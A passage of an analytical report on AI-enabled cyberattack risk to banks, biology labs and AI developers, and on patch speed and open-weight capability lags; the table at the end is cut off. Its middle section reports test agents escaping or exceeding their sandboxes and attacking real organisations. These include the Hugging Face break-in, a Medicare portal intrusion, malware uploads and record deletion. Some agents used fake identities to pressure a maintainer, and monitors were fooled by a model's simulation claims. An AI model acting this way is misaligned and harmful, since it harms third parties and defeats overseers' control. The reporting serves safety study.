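The victims were probably not as well defended as a large bank. The cybercrime centre said the attackers got in through unpatched software and badly configured servers. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) reports that the criminals' agents described in a 15 October advisory exploited old, well-known gaps. But IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) adds that successful intrusions continued at some firms that had taken corrective measures. In several cases,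 attackers came back to firms that had not fully fixed their weaknesses. A supervisor's record that a firm has responded to a warning is therefore poor evidence that the firm is now well defended.

A further advisory in CERT-In's *Advisories*, issued on 20 November, describes two separate findings. Organisations outside finance, including technology companies that support government-linked payments, had unauthorised payments, and AI agents were used to attack companies, government bodies and universities. The advisory doesn't attribute the payment cases to AI, although the headline in The Hacker News does. An assessor can cite Crafty Falcon as AI-assisted theft, but would need further evidence to count the November payment cases as well.

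Those payment cases still show a weakness in the recovery controls. The attackers altered business records or approval relationships, then relied on the legitimate payment process to move the money. A payment can pass every check if all the checks rely on the same false record. The Bangladesh Bank and Bybit thieves also deceived the people doing the checking. A check at another institution, using other information, saved most of Bangladesh's money. Reconciliation justifies a much lower estimate of risk only if the intruder can't reach the second set of records.

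### Attacks on many firms at once

The main objection to alarm is that the financial system has survived everything so far. Thieves took $81 million from a central bank and $1.5 billion from an exchange, and payments continued worldwide. Financial firms might be able to treat even a large increase in such thefts as a routine expense.

The objection is convincing for thefts from one firm at a time. Other banks can lend to the victim, trace its money and serve its customers because they are still working. An attack through shared software could stop them from helping, and no recorded attack has tested what happens then. The closest test was an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks. The main payment systems kept running, which is reassuring. But CrowdStrike wanted to help and withdrew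 the update within about 80 minutes, whereas an attacker would try to make recovery harder.

An assessor could hardly tell from a decade of isolated bank outages whether the banks' risks are independent or partly shared. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, the chance that ten or more banks have one in the same year is less than one in ten million. Now suppose that half of each bank's risk comes from a single supplier whose failure would stop all 100. The average stays at about one outage a year, but each year there is a one in 200 chance of losing every bank together. Even then, there is a 95% chance of going ten years without such a disaster.

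A large discount for defenses still seems justified for theft from a single well-run bank, because transaction limits and help from other banks can work even against a skilled attacker. There is much less evidence for the same discount when a disruption hits many firms through one supplier, and past thefts add almost nothing to that evidence. Aldasoro and colleagues recommend exercises that simulate a compromised supplier and a faster attacker. The most useful exercise would make many banks restore their systems at the same time, while the supplier is unavailable and some of the banks' records are wrong.

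## AI and biology laboratories

AI developers have to defend themselves against outsiders, as banks do, but they also have to protect outsiders from their own models, because they measure how dangerous a model is by telling it to break into computer systems. The usual precaution is to run the model in a sandbox, a virtual computer that should have no route to the internet or to the developer's other systems. Developers often switch off other safeguards for these tests, since a model that refuses to attack looks less capable than it is. Isolation is then the main protection, and developers trusted it much as weapons officials trusted an air gap.

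In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed that models they were running had attacked real organisations without being told to.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require building a working exploit. The models ran in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but the sandboxes could reach an internet-connected internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to get online. They then searched other companies' systems for the answers to their tasks.

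Hugging Face was the main victim. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on dozens of its servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the incident independently with METR. It counted about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face.

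OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that it could continue. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. An alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, finally led OpenAI to stop the tests.

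OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

The technical report concludes that autonomous agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments". This is stronger evidence than most of the criminal cases provide, because the agents found and exploited unknown flaws in a working company's systems. But "hardened" is OpenAI's untested description of the victim, and the agents started with 14 sets of user credentials already exposed online. They also used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base. Modal's technology chief told Axios that the platform itself was not compromised and that the customer had left the application open to anyone.

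Task difficulty also mattered. OpenAI models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. When agents couldn't solve the assigned task, they did something similar to the criminal who attacked firewalls in early 2026 and responded to strong defences by moving on to weaker victims. An assessor who lowers the risk estimate for a hardened target may therefore need to raise it for other organisations that could give an attacker what it wants.

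### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began with a request to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that an internal OpenAI agent first failed to get non-public data from one government body. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the portal held non-sensitive information about the health service. In September the government was still investigating but had no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or Services Australia's wider network.

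Monitoring and the portal's defences failed here, but isolation didn't, because the task required the internet. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

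### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic has identified four incidents, all in cyber tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers install code from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped once it recognised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

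Anthropic found all four incidents in later searches of its records. The first search found three, which involved six of roughly 141,000 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer who watched 1,000 runs closely would have a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The first search missed the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

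Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous.

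### AISI's July incident

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

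The worst attempt was to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team only noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. It stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for monitoring the test itself.

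| Incident | Isolation | Monitoring | Defences of the outside targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents broke through it | Missed or underrated several warnings | Failed, though the victim announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were involved |
| Medicare portal | Not intended, because the task was online | Missed the attack for almost eight weeks | Failed |
| Anthropic's four cases | A configuration error left the internet open | Found the attacks only in later searches | Failed |
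| AISI | Internet access was deliberate | Caught the activity after up to three days | Held against the most serious attempts |

### What working isolation would have prevented

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. This is very likely right, and it is partly good news, because a configuration error is easy to fix once somebody finds it. OpenAI has reported a similar error in an outside partner's test environment.

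The same argument is less useful for the Hugging Face incident. Better isolation would have stopped the agents, but OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox and thought it was good enough. The agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. In the Australian case, isolation would have made the task impossible. Many customers also want agents that can use the internet, so their protection depends on monitoring and on how the model behaves.

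The evidence on monitoring is mixed. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in its own cases. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. All these tests used incidents the developers had already studied, and the next incident will probably be harder to recognise.

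The evidence on behaviour is also unsettled. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 tried this in 56% of runs without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right because the tests differ, but an assessor can't treat Astra's result in OpenAI's test as a reason to stop worrying about isolation.

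Since July, the developers have added layers of defence. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It has also built network controls meant to prevent any one compromised service from opening a route to the internet by itself. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That limit is short enough to catch agents like those that took hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. But it depends on the alert coming early and staff acting on it, and on 27 June they let the test continue after an alert.

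The public list of such incidents may be incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had used an outside wiki as a message board, and quoted Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, as saying that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. Much of what is known therefore depends on what developers look for and choose to publish.

### Stealing a model

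A developer's defences also protect its model weights. If criminals use a model through the developer's service, the developer can filter their requests, monitor their activity and close their accounts. It can't do any of this to someone who has copied the weights.

RAND's five security levels for model weights correspond to these classes of attacker:

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
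|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top state's highest-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

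AI agents make these classes harder to apply. One person directing several hundred agents still counts as one person, but if the agents do the work of ten professionals, the operation belongs in the third class. A developer that has built defences for the second or third level may then face far more attackers who can beat those defences.

Anthropic excludes some attackers from its security claims, including state programmes that target it and groups that can build attack chains from zero-days. An assessor has no basis for assuming that Anthropic's defences greatly reduce the risk from these attackers. OpenAI announced stronger protection and encryption for its weights in August, but a list of measures does not show which class of attacker they would stop.

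An attacker may be able to use a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a vendor. This is less serious than stealing the weights, because the developer can withdraw access once it finds out. But it is another case in which a supplier's security mattered more than the target's own.

The theft of a leading model would also weaken the discount for many other targets. Suppose a criminal group has a 0.1% chance of breaking into a particular bank while the developer's safeguards limit what it can do with the best model, and a 5% chance with an unrestricted copy. If there is a 10% chance that the group obtains a stolen copy, its overall chance of success is about 0.6%, roughly six times its chance with the safeguards in place. The stolen copy accounts for about 85% of that risk. The bank's defences are the same in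 both cases, and every other bank faces the same increase at the same time.

A thief would still need expensive hardware to run a large model, but could rent it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can still offer protection after a theft, because the model never learned it. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found that it worked and was selective. However, the protection did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further, which a thief could try to do.

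### What a break-in could reach in a biology laboratory

Biology laboratories also hold files worth stealing, such as patient records, unpublished results and the genetic designs of pathogens. Copying patient records harms the patients immediately, but somebody would have to turn a stolen pathogen design into a living organism before it could hurt anyone. Much biological research is already public, so a skilled group may learn less from a stolen design than the word "design" suggests.

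Some laboratories use automated equipment that takes instructions over a network. An intruder could spoil experiments, falsify results or damage machines. But the equipment can only use materials that people have loaded into it, and staff may notice a run that nobody requested.

Companies that make DNA to order are more important targets than their size suggests. Many of them check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence resembles that of a dangerous organism. An intruder who corrupted this screening could remove a barrier that protects the public as well as the company. As with payments, the best protection is a second check that relies on records the intruder cannot reach.

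The physical controls are much harder to defeat over a network. Laboratories keep the most dangerous pathogens in locked storage inside restricted rooms, and in the United States people need a government security check before they can work with them. A hacker can't remove a sample remotely, and laboratory work still requires trained people, equipment and time. Models that are better at finding software flaws don't change this, but they could matter indirectly because electronic locks, alarms and inventories run on computers. A laboratory that also uses guards and regular physical counts would depend less on those systems.

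Nobody appears to have published a test of a frontier model against a high-containment laboratory, so an assessor has to rely on earlier breaches, none of which has a known link to AI.

### Breaches of laboratories and health agencies

In the best-known thefts, attackers took information. In December 2020, they stole documents about a Covid-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency, which approves medicines for the EU. Some later appeared online, and the agency said the attackers had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could damage trust in vaccines. In early 2021, Oxford University confirmed that hackers had broken into systems at a structural biology laboratory that had studied the coronavirus. The affected systems included machines for preparing biochemical samples, so the hackers had come close to physical equipment, though the university reported no effect on clinical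 research.

Other attacks disrupted laboratories' work. In June 2024, ransomware hit South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service, which runs the country's public medical laboratories. The attackers deleted parts of its systems, including backups. The laboratories could still process samples, but they couldn't send results in the usual way and had to telephone urgent ones. The same month, an attack on Synnovis, which tests blood for several London hospitals, forced the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. One of the hospital trusts later found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

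When attackers breach a well-known government research laboratory, they usually reach systems other than the ones it is known for. In November 2023, hackers stole the personal details of more than 45,000 people connected with Idaho National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre. The data came from a personnel system hosted by an outside provider, not from the laboratory's research networks. In July 2025, attackers exploited a zero-day flaw in Microsoft's document-sharing program, SharePoint, to get into systems at the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. The energy department said only a very small number of systems were affected.

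None of these breaches is known to have released a pathogen or helped anyone make one. This supports a large discount on the risk of those outcomes, although few of the attackers seem to have been trying to cause them. The same breaches support a much smaller discount on the risk of disruption and stolen records.

### When copying a file is enough

AI and biology laboratories need different estimates because the harm occurs at different points. If an attacker has a 10% chance of copying a model's weights, the chance of harm is also roughly 10%, since the thief would then have what the developer was trying to protect. If an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing a pathogen design and then a 1% chance of completing the physical work, the chance of harm is 0.1%.

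If better AI tools raise the chance of theft from 10% to 90%, both risks become nine times larger. The chance of losing the weights is then 90%, while the chance of harm from the pathogen design is still below 1%. Better hacking can't raise the risk of harm from the design above the chance of completing the physical work.

That limit holds only while the physical work stays difficult. A model that guided an unskilled group through it would raise the 1%, which is why developers assess help with biological weapons separately from hacking. Access controls on biological AI tools could also come to protect less than the tools' owners assume, even without any theft, because coding agents might be able to rebuild the tools from limited information. In October, AISI published a test of whether they can.

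Sabotage is the main exception to the comparison, because an intruder can shut down a testing service or corrupt its results without handling any biological material. A high-containment laboratory's locked freezers are a reason to greatly lower the estimated risk that someone attacking over a network will steal a pathogen, but not the estimated risk of ransomware in a hospital's blood-testing service.

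## How fast attack capability spreads and how fast defenders repair

A new AI model doesn't make a locked freezer any easier to open over a network, but it can make software easier to attack overnight. At first, this helps only people who can use the model. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, most criminals had no access to it. In assessing the threat from those criminals, an assessor could leave the discount for strong defences roughly unchanged until they got something equally capable.

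Defenders' time to prepare runs from a capability's first appearance in a restricted model to the day the attacker in the assessment can use it. In that time, they have to find the flaws the new model could find, fix them and get the fixes installed. Suppose they have eight months. If a software company needs two months to find the flaws and two to fix them, and its customers take three more to install the updates, they finish with a month to spare. If the attacker can use the capability after only five months, the customers are exposed for two months, even though the defenders work as fast as before.

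How long attackers wait for a new capability also depends on who they are. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington policy institute CSIS, most assessments suggest that China either already has comparable models or will develop them in slightly less than a year. Assessors therefore can't assume that a Chinese state operation will have to wait. Criminal gangs usually have to wait for the release of an equally capable open-weight model.

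### How far open-weight models trail

AISI estimates that recent open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a gap of 4 months. On cyber ranges, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of 7 months. AISI trusts the range result less because it has few ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

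These figures show how long open-weight developers took to match the closed models that came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that the figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match the much larger jumps those two models made. If the same lag applied, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026, but a larger jump might take longer to match.

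Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that the new models were on a long-standing trend and should not have surprised anyone. If so, there is less reason to expect a longer lag this time. But the forecast Meserole cited was for a software engineering test. On AISI's own cyber tasks, both models did much better than the trend predicted.

In July, Kimi K3 provided an early test of how far other models lag behind the best closed ones. It fully took over AISI's 32-step cyber range once, between three and four months after Mythos Preview first did. It completed none of ExploitBench's browser-engine exploits, which the best closed models often completed. The lag was therefore short for attacking an undefended network and longer for building exploits against well-maintained software, a skill that matters more against hardened targets. An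 assessor who applies one lag to every skill could overestimate or underestimate how quickly attack capability spreads.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once given initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive work. Moonshot AI has since released the model's weights, as TechInformed reports, so nobody can withdraw it.

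Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI's long range runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### What restrictions and refusals buy

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses its power to filter, monitor and ban users, just as it would if a thief copied them. People who download the model can often train it to stop refusing requests, and AISI found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered its tests.

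Restricting a model also gives chosen defenders a head start. In May, Anthropic said it had not released models like Mythos Preview to the public because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, joined the first 50 or so partners in late May. Together, they are still a tiny share of the organisations that need to find flaws in their systems.

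Defenders without access may wait as long as criminals do to get it, and even organisations with access can lose it. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A defender halfway through repairs could have lost the tool it depended on.

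Rivals can also shorten the wait through distillation, training one model on another's answers. Meserole warns that this transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole's organization, the Frontier Model Forum, has a commercial interest in stressing the problem because it represents companies whose models rivals copy, and the testimony doesn't estimate how many months distillation saves. Still, distillation can spread much of a model's ability even if its developer protects the weights perfectly.

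### How much AI helped less skilled people

Having a capable model doesn't guarantee that someone can carry out an attack with it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND to test how much AI helps less skilled people. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, half of them with access to AI models, attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

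The trial included three complete attack chains. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither the speed differences nor most of the differences in chain completion rates were statistically significant.

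If a small trial finds no statistically significant difference between novices with and without AI, that doesn't show that AI made no difference. Suppose 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and about 30% of them completed the attack chain. The margin of error on the difference would be around 20 percentage points, so the trial could easily fail to confirm a real gain of 18 points.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. The AI's refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests.

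The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All came out before Mythos Preview, and the trial measured how much they helped people who were working through the challenges themselves. By September 2026, the hacker who attacked 1,200 websites could leave most of the work to agents. The trial supports heavily discounting the threat from unskilled people using 2025 models on difficult targets, but it provides little evidence about what the same people could do with the agents of late 2026.

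### How quickly software owners fix flaws

Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than anyone fixed them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, according to its public ledger, as quoted by the security site Openwall (2026). Anthropic knew of 97 fixes. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 reported flaws that it counted as high or critical severity.

Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably leaves out the slow cases that were still open, so it would understate how long repairs take.

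In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called it "weird" that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws. Anthropic gave fairly ordinary reasons. Maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that period had not ended. Some publish fixes without announcing them. Others were already overworked, partly because of many poor AI-written bug reports, and several asked Anthropic to slow down.

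By about the end of August, the 90 days had passed for everything reported by 22 May, but the backlog remained. Garrity counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger and 2,096 that maintainers had received but not visibly fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. Maintainers would need more than five years to clear the flaws they had already received at the pace Garrity's count implies, or about a year and a half at the pace the dashboard implies. Many of these flaws are minor, so the backlog overstates the danger, but more than 23,000 further findings had not reached the ledger.

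Garrity also found 18 flaws that had been fixed before Anthropic reported them, presumably because the maintainers or other researchers had found them independently. Attackers can do the same, so keeping a flaw secret doesn't ensure that they won't find it.

Companies fix flaws much faster in their own code than in code where they have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to do the work. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws.

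AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar repair in detail. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to search a full copy of their research platform for configuration mistakes. One model started with an ordinary researcher's access and combined five steps to reach other people's data. Finding that route cost under £150 in computing, and the whole project cost under £1,000. AISI fixed the problems it found.

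Staff time was the larger cost. Asking a model to review the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to separate real problems from exaggerated ones. The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one detected some of it. Such a test can therefore show an owner which flaws to fix and how much to rely on detection.

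### Proving that software is safe

Defenders could avoid some of this repair work by proving that a type of flaw is absent. Formal verification means writing a computer-checkable proof that a program has a stated property. It has usually taken too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

If AI models could reliably write proofs that software is free of certain errors, these proofs would take less human work. For example, a model might prove that programs built from a particular library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided the programs do only one thing at a time.

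Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than a failed search for flaws, because no input within the limit could cause that error, however many an attacker tried. But it wouldn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or other software on the same machine. It also wouldn't rule out errors that the stated property leaves out. A program without memory errors could still show one customer's records to another, and an attacker could still log in with a stolen password.

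An assessor can give a formal proof a lot of weight for the exact property and software version it covers. A bank that uses one formally verified library among several hundred has blocked certain attacks, but its overall risk may hardly change.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, the owners of millions of websites had to rush to install a fix for PHP2Shell, two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the flaws let someone without an account run code on a server under certain conditions.

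Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that one flaw had already come up in a 2024 audit, but work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. PHP's security team could not agree on how to fix it, because each option risked breaking other software, and nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to take over a server.

That changed on 11 August 2026, when the security company Calif reported the flaws with a working exploit. Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. If four teams of auditors could find them, an attacker with similar tools might have done so too.

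The fix came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report and well within the 4 to 7 months by which open-weight models trail. But Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Rumours then spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. PHP brought the release forward by a day.

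Defenders have much less time once a fix is published, because attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) interviewed a member of the foundation's security staff, who said people can now turn a fix into an exploit much faster than before. This is why PHP was angry with Chainguard, a software distributor that published fixed versions more than six hours before the agreed time. Chainguard's customers were safer, but attackers could study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it.

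Website owners usually get PHP from operating system distributors, cloud companies and others who package the software, so the fix had to pass through them. PHP's team had prepared by giving distributors the fix early and helping them adapt it for versions that PHP no longer supports. It also worked with firewall companies to block attacks on sites that had not yet updated. Some companies and governments took their websites offline instead.

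The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive the fix. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which reported a version that was no longer supported.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attackers had sent more than 50,000 exploitation requests to one laboratory's decoys by 26 October. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity confirmed 35 successful attacks on separate decoys that were unpatched and deliberately easy to exploit. Nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation. Unit 42 had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm the connection.

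On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that there had been no wave of mass break-ins. The absence of mass break-ins may mean that the flaws were hard to exploit reliably on ordinary servers, or that the updates, firewall rules and shutdowns worked. The evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, though Trail of Bits said it had an unreleased exploit that worked on standard configurations. If so, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws would not have protected servers from a skilled attacker for long.

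UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that in July attackers were using a WordPress flaw about an hour and a half after the emergency fix came out. An organisation that installs critical updates within a day would have been safe from PHP2Shell's first confirmed successes but exposed to the WordPress attacks for most of that day.

PHP disclosed a related flaw two days after the emergency release. Barnes's interviewee considered it minor, and owners could protect themselves by changing a setting, but the permanent fix was still on its way when *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) covered the flaw on 19 November. Later that day, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported fixes for seven critical flaws. One of the fixes was needed because the original PHP2Shell fix was incomplete, so a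 server correctly recorded as fully updated on 22 October would still have been vulnerable.

### Where repair is slow

PHP was lucky that its foundation pays developers full time and that they could drop everything else. Even so, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time, who read each report and try to reproduce it before giving a verdict. Many smaller projects have one maintainer or none. A large bank that uses such a project's code can install a fix within hours of getting it, but first has to wait for someone to write it.

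CSIS says that small and medium-sized businesses, open-source projects, old networks and the industrial control systems of local water and power companies most need outside help. Meserole adds hospitals and local governments. Their unimportance may have protected such targets more than their defences did, and they lose that protection when attacks take less effort.

AI can already speed up some work in operational technology. In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 to reproduce attacks on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the laboratory's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. Operators could use such exercises to check whether a new defence works. But if they can change the plant's equipment only during a yearly shutdown, saving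 a few weeks of testing barely shortens the time they are exposed.

### Whether AI favours defenders in the long run

Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to eventually make software much safer, because developers will catch flaws before release. This argument has a sound basis, because attackers can't search unreleased software. A developer who checks every new version first therefore has an advantage that doesn't depend on how far open-weight models trail the leading models.

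But defenders still have to meet Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition of finding flaws faster than developers add new ones, and AI affects both rates. Suppose a program gains 100 flaws a year, and its developers remove half of all its flaws at the end of each year. The number left over settles at about 100. If AI lets them remove 90%, it falls to about 11. But if they also use AI to write far more code, so that the program gains 1,000 flaws a year, about 111 are left over, slightly more than before they had AI. This is a realistic concern, since CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new flaws in over 10% of cases, although better models could lower that rate.

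Fixes also have to reach the machines that need them. If half of the vulnerable servers never receive an update, even perfect developers can protect only the other half. Somebody has to pay to replace equipment that can't take updates, or to isolate it well enough that its flaws matter less. Defenders, including the small organisations that programmes like Glasswing have mostly left out, also need models about as good as the attackers'.

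CSIS argues that AI can strengthen defence if governments and companies act quickly, but won't do so automatically. It also admits that the best results for AI-enabled defence still come from pilots and controlled settings. It sees a significant risk that, during the transition, attackers will move faster than defenders who keep their old procedures.

The long-run claim is most convincing for software with a well-funded developer and automatic updates, such as a major browser. The developer can check each version for flaws before release and fix most users' copies within days. A local water company with unsupported control software has no developer to find and fix flaws. Better flaw-finding therefore helps its attackers first, and the company becomes safer only when it replaces or isolates the system.

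## How long such judgments last and how to date them

An assessment of that water company might stay accurate about its equipment for ten years but about its attackers for only a few months. Published judgements give some idea of how long a description of attackers stays accurate, because many have dates and later events have contradicted several.

### Eight dated judgements

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published two forecasts of how AI would change hacking. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. The table below combines them with judgements from AI developers and testers.

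The table lists judgements from organisations' own documents that AI could not yet do something needed to attack a defended system, was unlikely to do it soon, or had not shown that it could. Each judgement had to be specific enough for a later event to contradict it. The table excludes results from undefended ranges. For judgements that still stand, the interval runs to 5 December 2026. Other judgements would probably meet these criteria, so the table is a sample.

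| Published | Judgement | What happened later | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 24 January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI are "unlikely to be realised before 2025" | No public case contradicted it | Lasted its full 11 months |
| NCSC, 24 January 2024 | In the near term, building exploits and moving through networks "will continue to rely on human expertise" | AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in GTG-1002's campaign, September 2025 | 20 months |
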